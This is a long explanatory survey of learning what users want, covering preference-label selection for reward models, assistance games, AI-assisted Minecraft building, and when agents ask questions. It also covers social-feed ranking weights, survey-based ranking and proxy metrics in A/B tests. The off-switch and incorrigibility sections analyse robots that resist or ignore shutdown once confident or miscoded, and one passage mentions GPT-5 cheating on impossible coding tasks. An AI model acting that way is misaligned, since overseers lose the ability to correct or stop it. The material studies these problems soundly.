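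Two years later, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten small heads helped to pick two for comparison. Double Thompson sampling matched the quality that random choice reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. Picking the pair on which the heads disagreed most worked very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting poor responses.

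The ten heads shared one frozen language model, so they had even more in common than the models in Gleave and Irving's ensemble. Lack of diversity therefore can't fully explain the earlier failure. The newer algorithm also had far more pairs to choose from, because 100 responses make 4,950 possible pairs. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on typical comparisons, while Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how good a response the reward model could pick out of 100.

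Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended the approach to training the chatbot itself, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They updated the chatbot and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm selected the pair on which an ensemble of 100 heads disagreed most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the algorithm selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

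With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Uncertainty accounts for only part of this reduction in labels, because frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF. Frequent updates may also explain why choosing the pairs with the largest disagreement worked here, because an improving chatbot produces fewer poor responses that would waste a question. Asghari and colleagues expect a million labels to match a billion under ordinary RLHF, but they extrapolate this from curves fitted to no more than about 200,000 labels.

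Both Google studies used a larger reward model in place of human raters. Its answers were noisy, and in the 2024 study it would give the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time. But its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, without the errors people make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone. No one has yet shown a tenfold saving with human raters.

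### Uncertain pairs and unequal pairs

Comparisons that are informative for a reward model can be poor training material for a chatbot. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used various rules to choose two of the answers, and asked an AI judge which was better. They used the resulting data to train a chatbot with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four benchmarks for the chatbot and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

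| How pairs were chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Largest disagreement | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

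Double reversed Thompson sampling, one of two new rules in the paper, pairs the reply that one randomly drawn ensemble member scores highest with the reply that another scores lowest. In the example with four replies, it would compare A or B with C or D, even though both models already predict the same winner. DPO learns more from such a pair because the difference in quality is large. Double Thompson sampling often compares two strong answers, which leaves little difference for DPO to learn from.

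With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better chatbot than 60,000 random ones. But the methods in the last two rows of the table use no uncertainty estimate, and they did about as well for the chatbot. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the gap in quality between the two answers. The ensemble helps by finding a large gap after judging two answers instead of 30, without damaging the reward model, which the fixed Qwen pairing did. The ranking of methods also depends on the training algorithm, since random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets.

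Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such benefit when the candidates all came from the chatbot in training. Their method chose the prompts on which the chatbot's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap between them. It improved win rates no more than random choice did, and each round took about 20 times as long. But it did prevent some failures. With one judge, a small Gemma model trained with random choice lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks, with huge variation between runs, while the same model trained with their method lost none.

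This result is weak evidence about ensembles, because a chatbot's answers can vary without any uncertainty about the reward, as when there are many equally good ways to phrase a reply. But it suggests that a team should compare any selection rule with random choice, and count computing time as well as labels.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Labels collected in training can tell a model what people usually prefer, but not what this user wants today. Assistance games describe how a machine could keep learning that while it works. A game consists of

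- states s, and actions a_H for the person and a_R for the machine
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ describes what the person wants
- a probability distribution from which the starting state and θ are drawn.

The person knows θ, while the machine has only the distribution and the history so far. Both aim to maximize expected total reward, so the machine benefits from anything that reveals θ, including asking questions, being corrected and watching the person.

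Skeptic's *AI and Uncertainty*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Maggie Jackson, describes a demonstration from the laboratory of the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan. A robot arm carried a student's mug high above a table, and he pushed the arm down so that the mug would be safer if it fell. An ordinary robot went back to its old path as soon as he let go. A robot that was uncertain about its objective treated one push as evidence and carried the mug low from then on.

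Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot has a plan worth U to a person, and it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

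Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational person allows the plan exactly when U is positive. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof is the same as for the value of information, with the person's decision as the information.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect person | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
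|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as acting, though its advantage shrinks from 4 to 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the more confident robot does better by ignoring the off switch. The change comes at about 95%.

For a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

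Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

The derivative π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the plan's value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has reason to defer only if it is uncertain about that value and the person's decisions carry information about it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

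Engineers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched its real uncertainty. Extra uncertainty gave it more incentive to wait but made its actions less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

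### Robots that are wrong about what they don't know

The proof assumes that the robot's starting beliefs are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are wrong. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier name for assistance games.) In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

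If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot values it at 54. If θ is 0, the robot values it at 2, still more than the safe action. So the robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, even if it is told to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would do better not to use the robot.

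Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. In the off-switch example, suppose the correct probability that the plan is good is 80%, and a person who errs 10% of the time says stop. The command raises the probability that the plan is bad to 69%, so the robot should stop. If the robot had started out 99% sure that the plan was good, the command would raise the probability of a bad plan to only 8%. The robot would still expect the plan to be worth 7.5, treat the command as the person's mistake and carry on.

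One reply is to specify what guarantees deference. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent meets the paper's definition of shutdown alignment if the agent can infer the relevant hidden variable, can control whether it shuts down, and knows what the person has observed, and if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are demanding, and a person who errs 10% of the time violates the last one.

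Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on less, such as one small, verified piece of code that always obeys the command. In his example, this restores an expected value of 0.9, because the person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. But the protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works, and a robot with the wrong objective may have a reason to do so. A hard-coded switch is still worth adding, because it protects against errors in the beliefs that make the robot defer voluntarily.

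Even a robot with correct beliefs defers less as it learns, which is the core of Yudkowsky's objection. Russell told Jackson that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, partly because people aren't born with fixed reward functions. If people's preferences keep changing, the machine always has more to learn.

But permanent uncertainty doesn't guarantee permanent deference. A robot that always has a 3% doubt about its plan is 97% sure, which is past the 95% switching point in the example, so it would stop waiting. The size of the possible harm matters as much as the robot's confidence. If a bad plan were worth −2,000 instead of −20, the robot would keep waiting until it was more than 99.94% sure. Russell's reply is therefore most convincing for potentially catastrophic actions, provided the robot recognises how much harm they could do, which Carey's faulty robot did not.

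### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-authored by Russell and Dragan, introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint. The pair gains 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses 1 for each mistake.

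PPO failed at this because, early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places blocks wrongly and loses points, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward will follow. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan ahead.

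In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO built 7%. With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person took 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed more of the house than the person did alone.

The assistant also needs a realistic model of people during training. Models that assumed people act almost optimally produced the worst assistants. These models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

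Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three different assistants, without being told which was which. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer actions to build with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others. It got its information by watching and never asked a question in words.

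The experiment shows that planning under uncertainty about the goal can work at a much larger scale than before, but it does not test Carey's objection. The goal stayed fixed throughout, and the assistant's prior was roughly right because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also had no full RLHF system to compare with, because they found RLHF hard to apply in this setting.

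### When a chatbot or agent should ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as the actions in an assistance game. One language model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. They argue that ordinary RLHF discourages questions because it rewards single responses, whereas an assistant trained on whole conversations would benefit from asking.

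*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a system along these lines. It represents the user's possible goals in ordinary language, and the user can set the penalties for reading a question, writing an answer and getting the wrong action. The system decides whether to ask a question based on the value of the information it would gain.

Suppose an office agent is 85% sure that a user wants a flight on Tuesday. A wrong booking would cost the user $60 in fees and trouble, and a question would cost $2 in time and delay. Guessing has an expected cost of $9, so the agent should ask, assuming the user will answer correctly. At 98% certainty, guessing has an expected cost of $1.20, so the agent should book. The agent should ask when its probability of error is above 2/60, or about 3%, which is the same rule used for referring a scan to a doctor.

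The burden of answering a question varies between users and tasks. A question that takes seconds to answer in a chat can hold up an agent for hours if its user has gone home. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) therefore trains one model to adjust how often it asks according to numerical penalties stated in its prompt. A company could make the model ask more before a purchase and less before a web search, without retraining it.

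All of this depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. If the agent in the example reports 98% when it is right only 85% of the time, it books the flight and loses $9 on average instead of $2. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three image-and-text models on the simple task of working out which object a speaker means, with instructions to ask for clarification when uncertain. The models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question.

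Instructions can work better when a model's doubt comes from a visible conflict. On Zhong and colleagues' large impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag a task for a person, and flagging didn't require estimating a subtle probability.

Training can also improve the questions an assistant asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026) tested a trained assistant with real people and reports that its results matched the reference more closely than before training, and that it asked fewer yes-or-no questions. After adjusting for the number of questions, it also used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, because hidden reasoning fell by 1,551 tokens while visible output rose by 131. Computing costs fell, but users had slightly more to read, and the token count doesn't include the time they spent answering.

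## Product metrics as evidence of what users value

A booking agent can ask its user a question, but a social network that chooses from thousands of posts each time someone opens the app has to rely mostly on what people do. The usual method has two steps. A model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. The ranking system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

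score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(hide) + …

A company can check the predictions against what users later do, but it can't check the weights this way because they express how much each action matters.

### The weights that X uses

X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights of its For You feed in August 2026 and has changed some of them since. Antipov (2026) lists the August values in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, also describes a bonus for replies between users who follow each other. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, gives the values for around the start of December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

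| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to a mutual's original post | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August, many people took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X then added a code comment explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Reports are on average more than 1,000 times rarer than likes, so X uses a large weight to make them count at all.

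X is right about the counts, but the predictions still trade off at 468 to 1. If the chance of a report rises by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of a like has to rise by 47 percentage points to offset it. That ratio is correct only if a report indicates 468 times as much harm as a like indicates benefit. The rarity of reports doesn't justify the ratio, because the predicted probability already accounts for it.

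People at X choose these numbers. In July 2026, X's Nikita Bier announced a boost for posts by mutuals, or users who follow each other. He said the algorithm had lacked data on mutuals, so friends appeared less in people's replies, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). In the August code, a predicted reply counts for 5 points normally and 20 between mutuals.

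The penalty for "not interested" rose by exactly 10% between August and late September, by exactly 10% again by mid-October, and later by 5%. These round steps suggest that someone adjusts the weight and watches what happens, as engineers do with hand-written rewards. The changes can also be hard to interpret, because only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. The penalty grew, but the weight of a like grew faster, so "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like.

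### Two posts that change places

Suppose a user could see either of two posts at the top of the feed. Post A is a photograph of a local festival, and post B is an angry comment about politics. Neither author is a mutual. A reply counts for 5 points, and all predictions other than the chance of a reply are the same for both posts.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 4% |
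| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Score with the August weights | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| Score with the December weights | 0.054 | 0.039 |

B comes first under the August weights and A under the December ones. B would have stayed ahead if only the like weight or only the penalty had changed. Both sets of weights are plausible, since X used them within four months of each other. Averaging them puts B ahead by 0.051 to 0.048 and hides the difference in rankings. To choose between the two sets, a team needs evidence about how the actions relate to what users value.

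### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat the value of a recommendation as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and other actions are evidence about V. Instead of a weighted sum, the objective is

P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item).

No log records V, so the method needs an anchor, which is one action whose meaning the team is willing to assume. For Twitter's notifications, the anchor was the "See less often" button, and the assumption was that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The method also requires that

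- the button carries information about value whatever else the user did
- pressing it doesn't lead to any of the other actions
- once somebody has pressed it, their earlier actions reveal nothing more about whether they valued the item.

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications that they open but don't value, and on only 0.2% of the notifications that they open and reply to. Because 0.2% is a tenth of 2%, a tenth of the notifications they reply to must have had no value, so the probability of value after a reply is 90%.

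The 2% is not directly observable either. Milli and colleagues estimated such figures by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They also set the overall share of valued notifications to 50%. That choice affects the scale of the results more than their order, so the probabilities are more useful for ranking than as literal frequencies.

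The model was fitted to three days of data from millions of users. It has to specify which actions lead to which others, and adding a link from opening a notification to pressing "See less often" made a large difference. People often open a notification before pressing the button because they need to see the notification to judge it. The table shows the inferred probability of value after each action, without and with this link.

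| Action | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Watch the video | 25% | 77% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |
| Favourite (like) | 67% | 95% |
| Retweet | 72% | 96% |
| Stay for more than 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

Without the link, a click lowered the probability of value from 50% to 32%, so it appeared to be evidence against value. An even simpler model, which assumed that the actions were independent once value was known, produced mostly negative probabilities. These are impossible, so at least one of the model's assumptions had to be wrong.

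The full model also learned how actions combine. Spending a long time in the app raised the probability of value to 91% if the user had come in through the notification, but only to 64% if they had already been in the app. A weighted sum with one fixed weight for time spent can't express this.

X now makes some of these distinctions by hand, such as by giving more weight to replies between mutuals. It has also added a label for posts that solicit replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts don't count. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is active. The rule makes sense because a reply that the author solicited is weaker evidence of what the reader values.

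The order of the probabilities in the full model looks sensible, but Milli and colleagues did not rank notifications by inferred value or compare that value with survey answers. They recommend both kinds of check. The main difficulty is that the anchor defines what "value" means. Someone who replies in a rage and keeps reading never presses "See less often", so the model counts the reply as a sign of value. Quoting a tweet got a probability of 100% in every version, although people also quote tweets to mock them. A positive anchor has problems too. Milli and colleagues reject the favourite button because people use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

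### What engagement cannot reveal

Angry replies are one example of the wider problem that people do things they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, models users whose choices in the moment conflict with their considered preferences. The platform in the model tries to maximise what users get out of it, but it observes only how much they use it.

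A small example shows why good intentions are not enough. Suppose each worthwhile minute adds 2 units of value for the user, and every minute subtracts 1 because the user could have spent it on something else. Impulse can also keep people scrolling after the worthwhile posts have run out.

| | Worthwhile minutes | Minutes on impulse | Total minutes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
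| Feed with better posts | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Feed with more tempting posts | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

Both changes raise engagement, and the harmful one raises it more. If the posts become slightly more tempting, the user spends more than 10 minutes on impulse and the session as a whole leaves them worse off, so a user who thinks it over deletes the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces the same two patterns: long sessions from which users get very little, and changes that steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Some changes to content raise both engagement and users' happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy. The size of the rise in engagement doesn't show which is happening, so more engagement data would not help. A company that watches for people leaving would detect the problem only after losing them.

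### Comparing feeds with what people say

If behaviour can't show what users value, researchers can ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports an audit of Twitter that did this, with a preregistered analysis plan. The researchers compared the tweets that the engagement algorithm selected with those that users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

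The audit also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. This ranking contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may have favoured posts that users already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy for what users value.

The problem seems to have persisted under X's newer algorithm. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's For You and Following feeds against their answers. For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People choose whom to follow, so some gap between the two feeds would be likely even with ideal weights. But the study also found that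 users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, which would explain why ranking by engagement widens the gap.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted in their feeds, and a language model labelled the values in each post. The order of the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feeds. This is evidence that engagement is a poor guide to the values people choose, but it does not show that people are better off with the new order, since a random shuffle would also be uncorrelated with the old one.

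People may also care about things that no score for a single post can capture. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They considered the feed as a whole, such as whether it balanced perspectives, and they weighed trustworthiness against relevance. X makes a few feed-wide adjustments after adding up each post's score. The second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a later step spreads out similar posts. These settings are also objectives, and they are as uncertain as the weights.

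### Training on survey answers

Meta has tested survey-based rankings on a much larger scale. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook's short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Thousands of people answer each day, far too few to cover every video, so engineers trained a small model to predict the answers.

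The inputs to this small model include the main model's predictions of likes, shares and other actions. Training, rather than a product team, determines how much a predicted like counts, based on how much it helps to predict a good survey answer. The small model's prediction then becomes one more term in the main ranking formula, where someone still has to choose its weight.

| | Earlier rule of thumb | Survey model |
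|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than half of the videos that the old rule counted as matching a user's interests did not match them. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings are weak evidence of a wider benefit, because the model was trained to predict answers to the same kind of question. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed the risk of testing a system on the kind of feedback that trained it. The fall in violations is more independent evidence, but it is small.

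In a second Meta project, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and compared this question with two others. The survey appeared at random, whether or not the person had skipped the video, and the team reweighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

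The test was whether an answer helped to predict if the user would come back the next day.

| Added to the prediction | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that their question is the better signal, and it clearly is for predicting return. But return is also what the company wants, and the user in the impulse example could honestly answer "very likely". "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to a considered judgement, and it is not a worse measure of value just because it added nothing to the prediction. The result suggests that a team that picks its survey question by how well it predicts retention will tend to reject questions about anything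 else.

The project's ranking formula does make some allowance for doubt. If p is the predicted probability that a user would give a positive answer about returning, the system changes a video's score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β(0.38 − p), where the engineers choose β.
- Otherwise it leaves the score alone.

The engineers set the upper threshold so that at least 80% of the videos given a bonus would deserve it, and they aimed for 60% at the lower threshold. A prediction between the two doesn't affect the ranking. But the formula treats a p of 0.5 the same way whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

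In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (±0.026) and likes by 0.17%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. According to the paper, 14 days is too short to establish a lasting benefit to users. Still, both Meta projects reduced at least one sign of bad content without losing engagement, so a company can try this approach without first accepting a fall in its usual metrics.

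### Settling the order of the two posts

A team that finds posts like A and B could replay a week of logged feeds under both sets of weights and count how often the top posts change places. If they rarely do, the choice of weights hardly matters. Otherwise, the team should ask users about the posts that move.

The team could survey a random sample of people who saw posts like A or B, briefly asking whether the post was worth their time. If 60% said yes for A and 45% for B, about 90 answers for each kind would make the gap twice its standard error. Engineers could then fit the weights to the answers, as Meta did, instead of choosing between August's weights and December's. Until the answers arrive, they could randomise the order of the disputed pairs, which would also keep a post's position in the feed from biasing the results.

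Users' answers might differ, with some glad to have seen B and others wishing they hadn't. Then no single set of weights would suit everyone, and the team could fit weights for each user or let users choose. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces a tool for the second option, MySky, which lets people on the social network Bluesky see how their own feed works and change it.

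It would also be worth asking people a second question, whether they expect to return for similar posts. If A wins on one question and B on the other, collecting more answers will not settle which should rank higher. Someone at the company then has to decide which question better reflects the feed's purpose.

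## A/B tests and launch decisions on imperfect metrics

Most changes to a large product, such as new ranking weights, have to do well in an A/B test before everyone gets them. The company randomly splits users into two groups, gives one group the new version, and compares the average of a metric between the groups. If the new version raises viewing by 0.6 minutes a day, with a standard error of 0.2, the t-statistic is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses a common rule that counts a t-statistic above 2 as positive, below −2 as negative and anything in between as neutral.

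A team at Google typically tests an idea on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks, then takes promising results to a launch review (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, 2025). *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year.

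A team that commits to an overall evaluation criterion before the test starts cannot later pick whichever metric happened to rise. Reviewers can still weigh costs and benefits that the criterion leaves out.

The metric a company most wants to improve, often called its north star metric, is usually slow to measure. It might be the number of people still using the product every day in six months, while a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Even a metric that can be measured quickly may be too insensitive. A subscription service can see who cancelled during a test, but most changes to its recommendations affect cancellations too little to detect. Teams therefore base the criterion on faster or more sensitive proxies, such as clicks.

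### What the confidence interval leaves out

The confidence interval for the extra viewing time, about 0.2 to 1.0 minutes, accounts only for chance differences between the two groups of users. Viewing time may also be the wrong metric, and adding users to the test doesn't reduce that risk.

A larger test can make a team more likely to launch a useless change. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, simulated tests in which the true effects on a proxy and on the north star had a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a team launches whenever the proxy rises significantly, with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Chou's settings imply that the team would launch a change with no effect on the north star 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group, 45% with 20,000, and 50% with unlimited users. The rate rises because such a change usually still has a small real effect on the proxy, which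 a larger test is more likely to detect.

### Learning a proxy from past tests

A company with hundreds of finished tests can check which fast metrics predicted the slow one. Tripuraneni and colleagues, a team at Google, treat each test as a draw from a population of similar tests. Let N be a change's true effect on the north star, P its true effect on the proxy and P̂ the effect on the proxy that the test measures. They define the quality of the proxy as

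corr(N, P̂) = corr(N, P) / √(1 + s²/Var(P)),

where s² is the sampling variance of the measured effect. The numerator is high if the proxy tends to move with the north star. The denominator penalises a proxy whose real movements are small compared with the noise. Since s² shrinks as the number of users grows, the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Here is an example with two invented proxies:

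| Proxy | True correlation with north star | s²/Var(P) with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Clicks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Clicks are slightly better in the small test and much worse in the large one.

A team can also combine several proxies. If w contains their weights, the best mix maximises

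wᵀc / √(wᵀ(V + S)w),

where c contains the covariance of each proxy's true effect with the north star's, V is the covariance matrix of the proxies' true effects, and S is the sampling noise. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Investors use the same formula to find the portfolio with the best ratio of return to risk. Two proxies that rise and fall together won't both get large weights, for the same reason that an investor avoids buying two nearly identical shares.

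Estimating c and V is difficult because noise can make a proxy look better than it is. If the new version's group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, clicks and the north star both rise. In an artificial example from the paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but noise raises the correlation between the measured effects to 0.53. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that estimates the true variation and the noise separately.

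They tested the method on 307 past A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three hand-picked metrics. On tests held out from the fitting, the new mix of metrics had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an older method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single metric. Under the paper's assumptions, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true effect on the north star metric in only about 60% of tests. Many of the mismatches involve effects close to zero, so they matter less than that figure suggests. Still, much doubt remains even with the best available weights.

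The method also assumes that future tests will resemble past ones, which may stop being true once teams know what the proxy is. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The product team itself could then overoptimise the proxy by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without the habits that had made it a good predictor.

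### Sensitive proxies and reliable ones

Zito and colleagues, also working with Google's data, examined 70 metrics across more than 300 tests. The most sensitive metrics, meaning those that gave significant results most often, tended to have the weakest correlation with the long-term north star. The researchers therefore searched for mixes of metrics that are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither sensitivity nor correlation can improve without the other getting worse. The search produces a range of mixes, and a team has to choose one, partly on product grounds.

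The team then used its chosen proxy in over 500 more tests over six months. The proxy gave significant results 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star did. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time and the short-term north star about 40%. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these tests, and in other analyses it did so in less than 1% of cases.

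That record covers only tests in which the long-term north star had a clear result. Going by the published figures, these tests account for at most about a fifth of the proxy's significant results. In the rest, launching when the proxy rose would have improved the north star on average, but nobody can tell which launches improved it. Zito and colleagues recommend a long-term holdback, a group of users who get none of the changes launched based on the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the combined effect of those launches. The company also refits the proxy's weights every five or six months.

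### Predicting the long-term result

A surrogate index predicts each user's long-term outcome from their short-term behaviour. The analyst compares the average predictions for the two groups as if they were measured outcomes. This gives the right answer if the prediction model is right and the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term behaviour included in the model.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked such an index at Netflix. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. The team used a linear model to predict each member's daily average over 63 days from their first 14 days, then compared the conclusions based on these predictions with those based on the full 63 days.

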